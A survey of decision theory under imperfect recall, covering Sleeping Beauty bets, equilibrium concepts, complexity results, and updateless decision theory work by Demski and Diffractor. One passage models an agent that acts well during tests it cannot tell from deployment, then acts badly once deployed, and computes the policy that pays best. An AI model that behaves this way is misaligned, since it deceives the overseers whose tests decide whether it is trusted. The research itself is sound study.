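Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 on tails and which Beauty should buy for anything below about 67p, shows why each belief rule needs the right decision theory. The four combinations give these limits:

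| Belief in tails | Theory | Gain from buying at price x | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | Causal | 2/3 × (1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 67p |
| 1/2 | Evidential | 1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 67p |
| 1/2 | Causal | 1/2 × (1 − x) − 1/2 × x | 50p |
| 2/3 | Evidential | 2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x | 80p |

Sleeping Beauty buys twice on tails, so her calculation must account for the doubling exactly once. She can do this in her beliefs, by being a thirder, or in the consequences of her choice, by using evidential decision theory. A causal halfer does neither, so she turns down coupons that would make money on average. An evidential thirder does both, so she buys at 75p and loses 12.5p on average.

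A causal halfer can also accept a set of bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose someone offers her an even bet of £15 on tails before the experiment and an even bet of £10 on heads each time she wakes. She regards these bets as fair, so a tiny bonus will persuade her to take them. On heads she loses £15 and wins £10, and on tails she wins £15 and loses £10 twice, so she loses £5 either way. According to *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), the philosopher Rachael Briggs observed that only a halfer who is also a causal decision theorist can be exploited this way. An evidential halfer refuses the second bet because she expects to make it twice if the coin lands tails.

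However, thirding with causal theory doesn't always produce the best policy. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that it does in *additive* games, where the total expected payoff is the sum of contributions from individual information sets, and gives a counterexample outside that class. Additivity is much like the separability condition. When payoffs depend on several outputs jointly, correct beliefs about one's location may not be enough to produce the best policy.

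### Three solutions compared

Each solution corresponds to a kind of point on the polynomial:

| Solution | What the agent can change | Kind of point |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante optimal policy | The whole policy | The highest point |
| Evidential equilibrium, with generalised double halving | Its behaviour on all visits to one information set | The highest point that changing the variables of any one information set can reach |
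| Causal equilibrium, with generalised thirding | Its action on one visit | A Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point |

At a KKT point, no small change to the probabilities brings a gain in proportion to its size, as long as the probabilities at each information set stay between 0 and 1 and still add up to 1.

Although a policy applies to every visit, the slope of the polynomial can be found from the effects of changing one visit at a time. Suppose the agent makes an action slightly more likely on all its visits. The chance that this alters two visits on the same path is proportional to the square of the change, so for a tiny change the effects of altering single visits add up. The slope for an action is the expected number of visits multiplied by the value that a causal thirder gives that action. The driver's calculation was one case of this, which is why the slope of his payoff curve appeared in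 the difference between leaving and driving on.

Every ex ante optimal policy is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium. Tewolde and colleagues credit this result to Oesterheld and Conitzer, with Piccione and Rubinstein as forerunners. The main example in Tewolde and colleagues' paper shows that neither converse holds. At the first information set, the agent chooses left, middle or right. If it goes left, it faces the same choice again without knowing that it has already chosen. At the second information set, it chooses X or Y. It gets 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X; 1 for going right immediately and then choosing Y; and 0 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5lrx + ry, where l, r, x and y are the probabilities of left, right, X and Y.

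| Policy | Payoff | Causal equilibrium | Evidential equilibrium | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Right, Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Left or right with equal chances, X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent that always takes the middle can't earn anything by departing from its policy once, because the prize of 5 requires going left on one visit and right on the other. An evidential agent considers randomising on both visits, which is worth 1.25, so it departs. If the agent instead moves a probability of 0.1 from the middle and splits it between left and right, it gains only 0.0125, and a shift half as large gains a quarter as much.

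The policy "right, Y" also passes the evidential test. If the agent expects to pick Y, it should go right, and if it always goes right, it should pick Y. To get from 1 to 1.25, it has to change its behaviour at both information sets together.

The two gaps therefore have different causes. With only one information set, every evidential equilibrium is ex ante optimal, so an agent can do worse than the best policy only by considering its visits one at a time. Without absentmindedness, each path visits an information set at most once, so the two equilibrium concepts coincide, and any shortfall comes from holding the outputs at other inputs fixed. This second gap separates UDT1.1 from a UDT1 agent whose mathematical intuition treats those outputs as fixed.

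For the numbered copies, the slope of the payoff is 10(1 − 2p₂) with respect to p₁ and 10(1 − 2p₁) with respect to p₂. Both slopes are zero at (½, ½), so neither copy has a reason to change, although each wins only $5 on average. The other equilibria are "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse, and each copy wins $10 in both. If the program raises p₁ by d and lowers p₂ by d, each copy's average rises from $5 to 5 + 20d² dollars, which reaches $10 when d is ½. If it raises both by d, the average falls to 5 − 20d² dollars. The point (½, ½) is therefore a saddle, and the program can increase the average from there only by changing both probabilities in opposite directions.

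A stable policy can be worse than the best policy by any amount. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a game in which a person chooses left or right, forgets, and chooses again. "Left, left" is worth 1 and "right, right" is worth 2, but "left, left" remains stable even if the reward for "right, right" rises to a million.

### Predictors that do not run a copy

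These results treat every instance of the agent as an exact repetition of the same choice, but predictors often don't reproduce the agent's choice exactly. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether an agent can apply the same reasoning by thinking it may be a simulation inside the predictor.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that assigns probability ½ to being the predictor's simulation takes one box even on causal grounds. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and costs the agent $1,000 if it is real, so one box is better by $499,500 on average.

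Cooper and colleagues then consider a predictor that is right 75% of the time. In their model, it tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and predicts accurately, and on heads it guesses. The agent chooses twice on tails and once on heads, like Sleeping Beauty, so a thirder believes with probability 1/3 that it is the simulation, and a halfer with probability 1/4. With a million-dollar prize, both take one box, but with a $2,500 prize their choices differ. A policy of taking one box then averages $1,875, against $1,625 for taking both. A causal thirder values one box $167 more than both, but a causal halfer values it $125 less and wrongly takes both.

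In a harder case, Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice with amnesia in between and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − 4p³/3.

This would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea before each decision, then copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. There would be six simulations and one real Dorothea, so by generalised thirding Dorothea assigns probability 1/7 to being the real one.

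Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy always passes the causal test in such a model, but other policies can pass it too. With their payoffs, Dorothea's expected utility is 3F(p)² + 2 − 2p. She does best by cooperating about 88% of the time, which gives 2.19. Always defecting gives 2.08 and also passes the test, because a slightly higher chance of cooperating would make her worse off.

The approach extends to any predictor whose response changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities. If the response jumps, then in some problems no reasonable beliefs about being a simulation would lead a causal agent to accept the best policy. The main model also gives the agent only one input, so it covers imperfect prediction but not the coordination of outputs.

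### How hard the best policy is to find

With perfect recall, a computer can find the best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the tree. Under imperfect recall, deciding whether any policy is worth at least a given amount is *NP-hard*. Nobody has found a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and such a method would give a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

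One of the proofs shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Finding truth values that satisfy all the clauses is a standard NP-hard problem. The proof turns this problem into a game by making each variable an information set with the actions "true" and "false". Chance picks a clause, and the agent assigns values to the clause's three variables in turn and gets 1 if the clause is true. When the agent assigns a value to b, it doesn't know which clause chance picked, so it must give the same answer for every clause that contains b. A policy earns 1 with certainty exactly when its answers satisfy the formula.

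This game has no absentmindedness, and the agent has only two actions at each information set. The problem is also NP-hard with a single information set and a tree three levels deep. Accepting a slightly worse policy does not help much. Unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, no method can guarantee a policy within an arbitrarily small fraction of the payoff range from the best one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the precision required.

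The same barrier applies to finding an evidential equilibrium in general. If the game has one information set, such an equilibrium is the best policy, so finding one is no easier than finding the best policy. Deciding whether some evidential equilibrium is worth at least a given amount is also NP-hard. In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues found that the search is easier if the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit. It is then *PLS-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable by making improvements until none remains, a process that may take an enormous number of steps.

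Finding a causal equilibrium to very high precision is *CLS-complete*, which means it is among the hardest problems in CLS, the class of problems that one can solve by moving along a smooth surface until the slope offers no further improvement. The 2023 paper proved membership in CLS only for games with a known lower limit on how often the agent visits any information set it can reach. CLS-complete problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, but computer scientists believe they have no fast solution. At moderate precision, where the permitted error shrinks only polynomially, a computer can find a causal equilibrium in polynomial time. Finding the best causal equilibrium is again NP-hard.

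Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Causal equilibria are easier to find, which is a reason to use them as a practical target but a weak reason to regard them as correct. They are easier to find partly because more policies qualify, including "middle, X", which earns nothing. These are also worst-case results, so an agent with few inputs may still be able to compare all its policies, as the numbered copies do.

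### Several players, and the value of an action

The 2024 paper extends the three solutions to games with several players. The optimal policy becomes a Nash equilibrium between players who each choose a whole policy, and such an equilibrium may not exist. In one example, a penalty taker chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she is predictable, the goalkeeper can dive to the side she favours. If she tosses a coin each time, her two choices often fail to match, and against a goalkeeper who is equally likely to dive either way, she would do better by always choosing the same side. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether a game has even an approximate Nash equilibrium belongs to a complexity class thought to be harder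 than NP.

When there are several players, an evidential equilibrium may not exist either. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) proves that a causal equilibrium always exists. Finding one is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

The 2024 paper also changes how the agent measures the gain from acting differently. Suppose the agent reaches one part of a tree with a small probability ε, and once there it could gain 1 by going left instead of right. Going right loses 1 when measured from that part of the tree, but only ε when measured by prior expected utility. Tewolde and colleagues think the first measure may suit humans, who care about their present selves. They argue that teams and AI agents should use the second, because what matters is an action's effect on the agent's overall performance.

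At places the agent does reach, the two measures agree on exact equilibria, because dividing by a positive probability doesn't change which action is best. They differ when the agent tolerates small errors, because an agent can act badly in rare situations and still be close to an equilibrium by prior expected utility. They also differ at places the agent never reaches, where the first measure requires beliefs about an event with probability zero, while the agent's actions have no effect on prior expected utility. This technical advantage of prior expected utility allowed Tewolde and colleagues to drop the 2023 condition about rarely visited information sets. It doesn't help an agent move from a poor equilibrium to a better one, because both are already stable by the measure they recommend.

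### Programs that forget, and tests on 61 problems

Game theorists long treated imperfect recall as a curiosity, partly because people don't forget according to fixed rules. Tewolde and colleagues point out that software can forget this way. Users may deploy the same program in many places, with no instance having access to what the others have observed. Other agents may simulate a program before dealing with it, and the program then acts in the real world with no record of what it did in the simulation. Privacy rules may also require a program to delete what it has learned. One of their examples is a driving assistant that takes over after the driver makes a serious mistake and has to estimate the driver's skill without being allowed to store information about them.

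A driver who could count exits would get home every time and earn 4 instead of an average of 4/3. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues show in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* that the gain from perfect recall has no upper limit in general.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built a collection of test problems and ran optimisation methods on 61 of them. The problems are of three types:

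- In *simulation problems*, a tester runs an agent in simulated situations that it can't tell from real ones and deploys it only if it behaves well.
- In *subgroup detection*, an agent searches a network for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget the unsuitable ones it has examined. It is like playing Battleship without remembering one's misses.
- In *random problems*, the trees are between 4 and 15 levels deep, with random payoffs and 3 to 5 actions at each decision.

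One simple simulation problem shows how a stable policy can fall short of the best one. The agent gets 10 for acting badly once deployed and 1 for acting well, but nothing if it acts badly in a test. The tester may test it twice. If each test goes ahead with probability 4/5, an agent that acts well with probability g expects

(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

Always acting badly is worth 2, and always acting well is worth 1. The best policy is to act well about 55% of the time, which averages 2.43. But always acting badly is a causal equilibrium. An agent following that policy would expect acting well once to yield 1.8, because it would then either fail the next test or waste its only real opportunity.

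The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the highest point and can prove it has found it, with seven methods that look only for a KKT point. Three use forms of gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the probabilities in the direction of steepest improvement. The other four use forms of *regret matching*. For each action at an information set, basic regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero.

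Each of the seven started from 12 random policies, and the researchers reported the median result. Most runs had a limit of four hours. The table gives the number of problems, out of 61, on which a method met its stopping test, and the number on which it matched the best value that any method found:

| Method | Met its stopping test | Matched the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 17 | 22 |
| Gradient descent | 44 | 27 |
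| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 60 | 37 |
| Regret matching | 51 | 43 |
| RM⁺ | 55 | 43 |

Gurobi rarely finished on trees with more than about 100,000 nodes in simulation problems, or 20,000 in the others. The largest trees had over 20 million nodes. Regret matching needed no tuning, whereas the researchers chose the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. On a simulation problem with 4 million nodes, the regret matching variant RM⁺ finished in 7 minutes, AMSGrad in 21 and gradient descent in 45. But on a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad took 23 minutes and RM⁺ took more than three hours, though RM⁺ found a policy worth 16.36, compared with 15.87 for AMSGrad.

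The equilibrium such a method finds can depend on its starting point. For the numbered copies, gradient methods taking small steps lead to "A on 1, B on 2" if p₁ starts above p₂, and to "B on 1, A on 2" if it starts below. If the two start equal, the methods lead to (½, ½) and $5. Both copies must also use the same starting point, for the same reason that they must break ties the same way.

In the tabulated results, Gurobi finished only on small simulation and detection problems, and the local methods also found an optimal policy on all of these, usually within a few seconds. On three random problems with 24,000 to 42,000 nodes, Gurobi ran out of time but had found policies worth 0.72, 1.00 and 0.69, while the best median results listed for the local methods were 0.68, 0.95 and 0.65. The researchers also constructed a problem in which gradient descent and regret matching both settle on a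 policy that is arbitrarily worse than the best.

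## Agents that cannot examine every policy, 2017 to 2026

The methods that Tewolde and colleagues tested all start from a complete description of the problem. An agent in the real world has to work out for itself what depends on its program, and what it has learned by then may lead it to choose badly.

### A predictor weaker than the agent

In 2011 Slepnev described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor's whole calculation before choosing. The predictor has little computing power but is good at drawing general conclusions about programs. The boxes and sums are the same as before. LessWrong indexes discussions of the puzzle under *Agent Simulates Predictor*.

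An agent that runs this long calculation finds out what is in the opaque box. The box holds $1,000,000 if the prediction was "one box" and nothing if it was "both boxes", and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. The agent now knows the prediction as a mathematical fact and treats it as fixed, so it takes both. The predictor can tell that a program of this kind takes both boxes whatever the calculation shows, even though it can't follow the calculation itself, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, and a slower agent might have got the million. Dai found the same problem in 2009, with the program that lost a prisoner's dilemma because it could simulate its opponent.

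Suppose the agent instead treats the result of its simulation as an input. It then has four policies:

| Policy | Winnings |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the simulation shows | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the simulation shows | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor expects | $1,000,000 or $1,000, depending on the prediction |
| Do the opposite | $1,001,000 or $0, and the predictor is wrong either way |

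If the predictor can recognise the agent's policy, only the first policy is sure to earn the million. An agent can safely run the simulation if it has already settled on that policy.

Dai's instructions for UDT1.1 tell the agent to set its input aside while it compares policies, but they don't mention facts the agent works out for itself. If it compares the four policies after computing that the box is empty, it may treat the prediction as fixed and choose to take both boxes. The agent therefore also has to choose its policy before it computes whether the box is empty.

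Some people doubt that the agent makes a mistake here. In the comments on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, which studies a proof-searching agent, one reader granted that taking both boxes might be right, because the agent's formal system doesn't prove that the predictor's is consistent, but still found it worrying that the system proves that taking one box yields $0 and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. Elsewhere on LessWrong, a commenter argued that if the prediction is already settled when the agent simulates it, so is the agent's decision, and that the choice that matters must then have come earlier, when the agent faced an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

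### Choosing a policy after a little thought

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) turned this idea into a procedure. His agent gets its probabilities from a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It works like a betting market in which simple trading programs buy and sell bets on statements. The prices serve as probabilities, and traders that bet well gain influence. Early on, the prices can be almost anything, but after the market has run long enough, it gives a distant digit of π a 10% chance of being 7 until it has time to calculate the digit.

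The agent has time to run the market for n steps. It stops for a moment at a much earlier step, f(n), and chooses a policy:

policy = the p that maximises E(U | policy = p), using the beliefs at step f(n)

output = what that policy returns, given the beliefs at step n.

If n is a million and f is the logarithm to base 2, the agent chooses its policy at about step 20. The policy's input is all the market's probabilities at step one million, so the agent decides in advance how to use what it will learn later. It occasionally adopts a random policy to learn what the policies it normally avoids would do. The list of candidate policies has to grow slowly as n increases. If it grew too fast, the market's estimates for most candidates would be poor, and the policy that looked best would tend to be one whose value was overestimated.

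The problem with the weak predictor now involves three computations. The agent's choice of policy is the shortest, the prediction takes longer, and the agent's full deliberation takes longest. The predictor has time to reproduce the choice of policy and responds to it, so the agent does best with a policy of taking one box. Demski also considers a predictor that puts money in the opaque box in proportion to the chance that the agent will take only that box. Each percentage point of that chance adds $10,000 to the box, and the agent could gain only $10 by giving it up, so it takes one box every time. If the predictor instead fills the box whenever the chance is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time and the box will still be filled.

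Counterfactual mugging works the same way if Omega replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. By the time Omega asks for the $10, the agent has computed the digit and knows it has lost. But at step f(n) it couldn't yet tell whether the digit was even, so it valued a policy of paying at $45, and it pays. If the digit was easy enough to compute by step f(n), the agent refuses.

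In another test, *XOR blackmail*, an honest predictor sends a letter saying that either the reader's house has termites or the reader will send $100, but not both. In the version Diffractor uses, termites have a 1% chance and cost $10,000. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever the house has no termites and loses $199 on average, while someone who would refuse gets it only when there are termites and loses $100 on average. After opening the letter, a reader might see paying as good evidence that the house has no termites. At step f(n), Demski's agent can see that neither policy changes the chance of termites, so it chooses not to pay.

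### How early to choose

Demski called his method a "dirty trick" because it depends entirely on f, which he had no principled way to choose. The agent must wait until its beliefs are sensible, but not so long that it learns the fact it would do better to ignore. A slower-growing f lets the agent pay in more versions of the mugging, including those with easier digits. But the agent also takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies, because it relies on cruder beliefs.

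Sometimes an agent has no chance to choose its policy before it learns that it exists. For example, a creator who wants flowers planted might run an agent only after checking that it will plant them. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never exist. If it chooses its policy before it knows whether it exists, it will plant. But the creator may have given it axioms about itself, or sensory data, from which it can immediately infer that it exists.

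Readers of the post suggested ways around the problem. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the very start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that its initial beliefs would be too poor to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested adding an even younger market to decide how to use the market that picks the policy. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the subject, answered that extra layers give more protection against unwanted knowledge but also give more control to a very early market that knows little. He considered the general problem unsolvable, because the agent would have to learn enough to keep its beliefs from being too chaotic without learning the harmful fact, and it could do that only if it already knew which information to use.

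In his answer to Ngo, Demski thought it better to find a way to respect human intuitions about which things an agent should be updateless about. An AI that ignored too much of what it knew could hand control to beings that people don't think exist. If it ignored too little, it could miss chances to cooperate.

The number of policies is another difficulty. A policy that responds to every price in the market would need an enormous table. *Predictable Exploration* suggests using policies that respond to only a few key beliefs. With three yes-or-no beliefs and two actions there are only 256 policies, but somebody has to decide which beliefs are key.

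Nor does every problem yield to a suitable f. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an agent that can stay on its side of a bridge, worth 5, or cross, worth 10. A troll will blow up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, if the agent crosses as one of its random experiments. Crossing on purpose is therefore safe, but the agent talks itself out of it:

1. Suppose that, when it chooses its policy, it has a proof that crossing yields 0.
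2. It then chooses not to cross, so if it does cross, it must be experimenting, and the troll blows up the bridge.
3. So if it can prove that crossing yields 0, crossing does yield 0.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that crossing yields 0, and it stays where it is.

As long as f keeps growing, the agent will eventually find this proof. Demski offered the argument as a sketch he hadn't checked in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth badly wanted to cross. Demski replied that the trader would go bankrupt as soon as the proof was found, at least if the market immediately accepts whatever it proves, but he agreed that somebody should check.

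He also noted that an agent which has chosen a policy can't think further about whether it chose well, unless the policy provides for it. Agents with different amounts of computing time may also choose different policies, which one LessWrong commenter considered a reason not to rely on UDT for coordination. Two numbered copies win because they carry out the same search, but if one thinks for longer, they may pick different winning policies, return the same option and lose. To avoid this, each copy would have to keep track of how much computing the other had done.

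By 2019 Demski suspected that UDT was "wrong in spirit rather than only in detail". *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes two early hopes about dealing with other agents. A UDT agent might choose a policy that gave others a reason to cooperate, or it might take its own cooperation as evidence that other UDT agents would cooperate too. Demski concluded that neither hope worked out without further conceptual breakthroughs, and he connected the failure with UDT's trouble with logical uncertainty. The weak predictor shows one possible connection. The agent gains by fixing its policy before it knows what the predictor will do. If two agents can both gain this way, they may enter a *commitment race*, in which each has a reason to commit before it has thought very much and they may commit to incompatible policies.

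### The size of the search

Diffractor tried to help with this work and wrote up the results in *UDT1.01*, a series of posts that began in March 2024. The name indicates that the theory falls between UDT1.0 and UDT1.1, much closer to UDT1.0.

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, with two possible observations and two possible actions at each. Its input is the string of observations so far, which can be zero to nine observations long. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such strings, and a policy picks one of two actions for each, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. An eleventh step would square that number and then double it.

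No search method can avoid this in general. An environment could pay 1 to an agent with one particular policy and 0 to an agent with any other. The losing policies all score the same, so testing one rules out only that policy. Improving one output at a time works only when the search starts from one of the 1,023 policies that differ from the winner at a single decision point, because from any other losing policy no single change raises the payoff.

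The NP-hardness results for imperfect recall concern decision trees small enough to write down. An environment that can respond to the agent's entire policy may be too large even to describe, because it may need a separate entry for each policy. UDT1.1 assumes that the agent has all this information in its prior, and Diffractor complained that nobody explains how it got there. Learning theory shows that no method can learn to do well in every conceivable environment, but a method can do well in a restricted class, so Diffractor looked for a class that still contained interesting predictors.

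### Effects that add up

The separability condition requires each output to make its own contribution to the payoff. Diffractor imposed a similar condition one stage earlier, on the probabilities of observations. Let p(k) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 at decision point k. An environment is *locally affine* if, at every decision point h,

P(the next observation is 1, given h) = c + Σₖ m(k) · p(k),

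where the constant c and the numbers m(k) depend on h but not on the policy. If m(k) is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 at k raises the probability by three percentage points, whatever the agent does elsewhere. The sizes of these numbers, ignoring their signs, form what Diffractor calls the *influence measure* of h. It records how much the agent's behaviour at each point affects what happens at h.

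For the ten-step problem, this requires 1,024 numbers for each of 1,023 decision points, or about a million altogether. In almost any smooth environment, small changes to a given policy have an approximately affine effect, just as a curve is approximately straight over a short distance. An agent with a good idea of its own policy could therefore use the approximation in environments that don't meet the condition.

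If the formula always gives valid probabilities, it also limits how strongly predictors can respond to the policy. The policy most favourable to observation 1 takes action 1 wherever m(k) is positive, and the least favourable takes it wherever m(k) is negative. The probabilities under these two policies differ by the sum of all the influences. Both must lie between 0 and 1, so that sum is at most 1. The environment that rewards a single policy violates this limit. An agent following the winning policy would lose everything if it changed its action at any of the 1,023 points, so the influences there add up to 1,023. The limit doesn't apply to the approximations, which can give "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

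Influence measures also help show when an agent should stop deferring to its earlier self. Suppose the agent reaches a point with a prior probability of 0.001, and its action there has an influence of 0.03 on the first observation. Anything it achieves from then on is weighted by only 0.001 in the prior expected utility, so the action's effect on the first observation, through some early prediction, may matter thirty times as much. When the influence is smaller than the probability, the action's ordinary consequences usually matter more.

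In environments that respect the limit, the agent should expect to meet, on average, at most one point whose influence on the first observation exceeds its prior probability. The expected number of such points it meets is the sum of their prior probabilities, which is less than their total influence, and that is at most 1. An agent on a very unlikely path might still keep deferring to its earlier self forever.

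Adding effects on probabilities doesn't make the payoff separable. In Diffractor's *Surprise Game*, the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The monster prepares with the same probability p with which the agent fights. Each probability varies linearly with p, but the agent's expected payoff multiplies two of them:

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

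This is highest at p = ¼, where it equals 0.5625.

A UDT1.01 agent starts from its beliefs about its own policy, works out which action it would be best to take slightly more often, and takes that action, rather than searching for the best policy directly. In the Surprise Game, it fights if it thinks its chance of fighting is below ¼ and plays safe if it thinks the chance is above ¼. If its beliefs about itself are good, they settle near ¼, and it fights about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin. The monster must be unable to compute each decision, or it would be prepared for every fight.

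The method can settle on an inferior policy. In the umbrella problem where the neighbour pays for consistency, an agent that believes it never takes the umbrella will see no gain in taking it slightly more often after either forecast, so it will keep getting 9 instead of 10. Diffractor accepted this, hoping that such an agent would usually find a good policy in a large problem, where it has very many probabilities to adjust. The tests on the 61 problems with imperfect recall provide some support for this, since simple local methods did well on most of them. They are weaker evidence about an agent that has to estimate its own policy, because those methods had access to the exact policy.

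### Observations with no entry in the table

An agent's policy doesn't include everything that affects its decision, and much is left out. Before choosing a policy, the agent has to estimate how much an action would influence a prediction, or what it is likely to do elsewhere. It reaches these estimates by thinking, and would act differently if they came out differently. Diffractor calls them *unplanned observations*, to distinguish them from *plannable* observations, for which the agent prepares a response.

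The problem gets worse if the table includes situations such as "I have just concluded that this action has an influence of 0.03", because the agent would then need estimates for them. It could get those estimates only by thinking more, which would produce further unplanned observations. No agent can plan its response to everything, because planning itself produces information.

So an agent sometimes does better by waiting. In the original umbrella problem, an agent that decides before the forecast can get 6 at best, while one that waits gets 7. More generally, an agent that chooses after learning something does at least as well on average as one that chooses beforehand, provided that the later estimates are sound and nobody responds to the delay. The case of the weak predictor is an exception, because the predictor can see a commitment the agent makes now but may not be able to work out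 what the agent would choose after long reflection.

To balance these considerations, UDT1.01 adds up four kinds of effect for each available action.

*Causal* effects are those on the agent's future, and here the agent uses its present beliefs.

*Retrocausal* effects are an agent's effects on events in its past, through predictions of what it will do. The usual example is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to town only after predicting that he will pay $10,000 on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker might think the ride can no longer depend on his payment. For these effects, the agent relies on the beliefs it held while the outcome was still open, because any later self would regard it as settled.

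*Acausal* effects are effects on courses of events that didn't happen, such as the reward in counterfactual mugging. The agent evaluates these using the beliefs of its latest self that didn't know which way things would go. An even earlier self would have known less and preferred to wait.

Diffractor hadn't expected the last term, which came out of the calculation. The term corrects for mistakes that an earlier self could foresee, particularly a later self's failure to account for the special power of early commitments.

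Because the agent adds these effects together, no promise is absolute. It may ordinarily keep a promise worth one life, but break it if the present stakes are far higher than it earlier imagined. Tracking only how its later actions affect its present expected utility also shortens the description again, so the agent needs a couple of thousand numbers for the ten-step problem instead of a million. For example, it may have learned that refusing to reveal secrets tends to benefit it, without knowing exactly who would otherwise have predicted what.

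Consider an agent that responds to each plannable observation by running some mixture of algorithms on whatever unplanned information it has. Diffractor's main claim is that, for any such mixture, adding a little more UDT1.01 at any of these observations helps at least as much as adding a little of any other algorithm. This guarantee is only local. UDT1.01's recommendation depends on what the agent believes about the rest of its policy, so if the agent is already stuck, UDT1.01 may recommend keeping the current policy.

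The claim also rests on assumptions that Diffractor describes as "concerningly strong", and a logical inductor can't yet supply the beliefs that the algorithm needs. The fifth post is about getting a logical inductor to hold implicit beliefs about very large sets of possibilities, which Diffractor saw as a necessary step. Diffractor planned to present the algorithm in the eighth post. In December 2025 the series page still listed only five of the ten planned posts, so it included neither the full algorithm nor a proof of its advantages.

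### Whether an agent would rewrite itself

Even if a practical rule is found, an agent that can edit its own program might not keep it. Demski and colleagues ask when such an agent would have no reason to change its program. They say that a design *tiles* if it persists in this way, as a pattern repeats across a floor. Their motivation is AI safety, since a safe design is of little use if the system would choose to replace it.

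They break a policy into *policy-points*, each made up of one input and its output. The umbrella carrier's policy has two. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they change the output at one or more other policy-points. Every policy with self-modifying actions must have an *effective* policy, an ordinary policy that produces the same outward behaviour from the start.

A UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent, if the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. This is because any self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as an ordinary policy that behaves the same way.

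Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, so the agent never has to trust a later one. They wanted a result for realistic agents, which can't predict exactly what they will do later. UDT1 seemed more promising because a UDT1 agent makes each decision when the input arrives and has to reason about its other decisions without knowing them.

However, a UDT1 agent may have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose the umbrella carrier expects to leave the umbrella at home under either forecast, which is worth 9 with the neighbour's payment. Now suppose it has an extra option after a forecast of rain, which is to take the umbrella and edit its program so that it also takes the umbrella after dry forecasts. If the neighbour's prediction takes the edit into account, this option is worth 10, and the agent will choose it. To exclude such cases,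 Demski and colleagues first assume that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's outputs also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. Under this assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", UDT1 has no reason to modify itself, but only because the assumption removes the problem that UDT1.1 was designed to solve.

Their main theorem replaces it with narrower conditions:

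- A self-modifying action changes exactly one other policy-point, and it can't install a further self-modification there.
- Changing a policy-point in this way is worth the same as having had that output all along.
- The agent knows that it follows UDT1, though it needn't know what UDT1 will recommend.
- The best output for one input doesn't change when the agent considers it together with the best ordinary output for another.
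- The agent expects its later choice of the best option to be worth at least as much as the best option it can identify now.

Under these conditions, a UDT1 agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. In the proof, the agent reasons about its own decision rule, as its designers wanted, but the last condition is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The condition about combined outputs still excludes much of the coordination that makes UDT1.1 useful. Demski and colleagues present all their results as "mathematical sketches", and the proofs assume an agent that can reason about its own probabilities without paradox.

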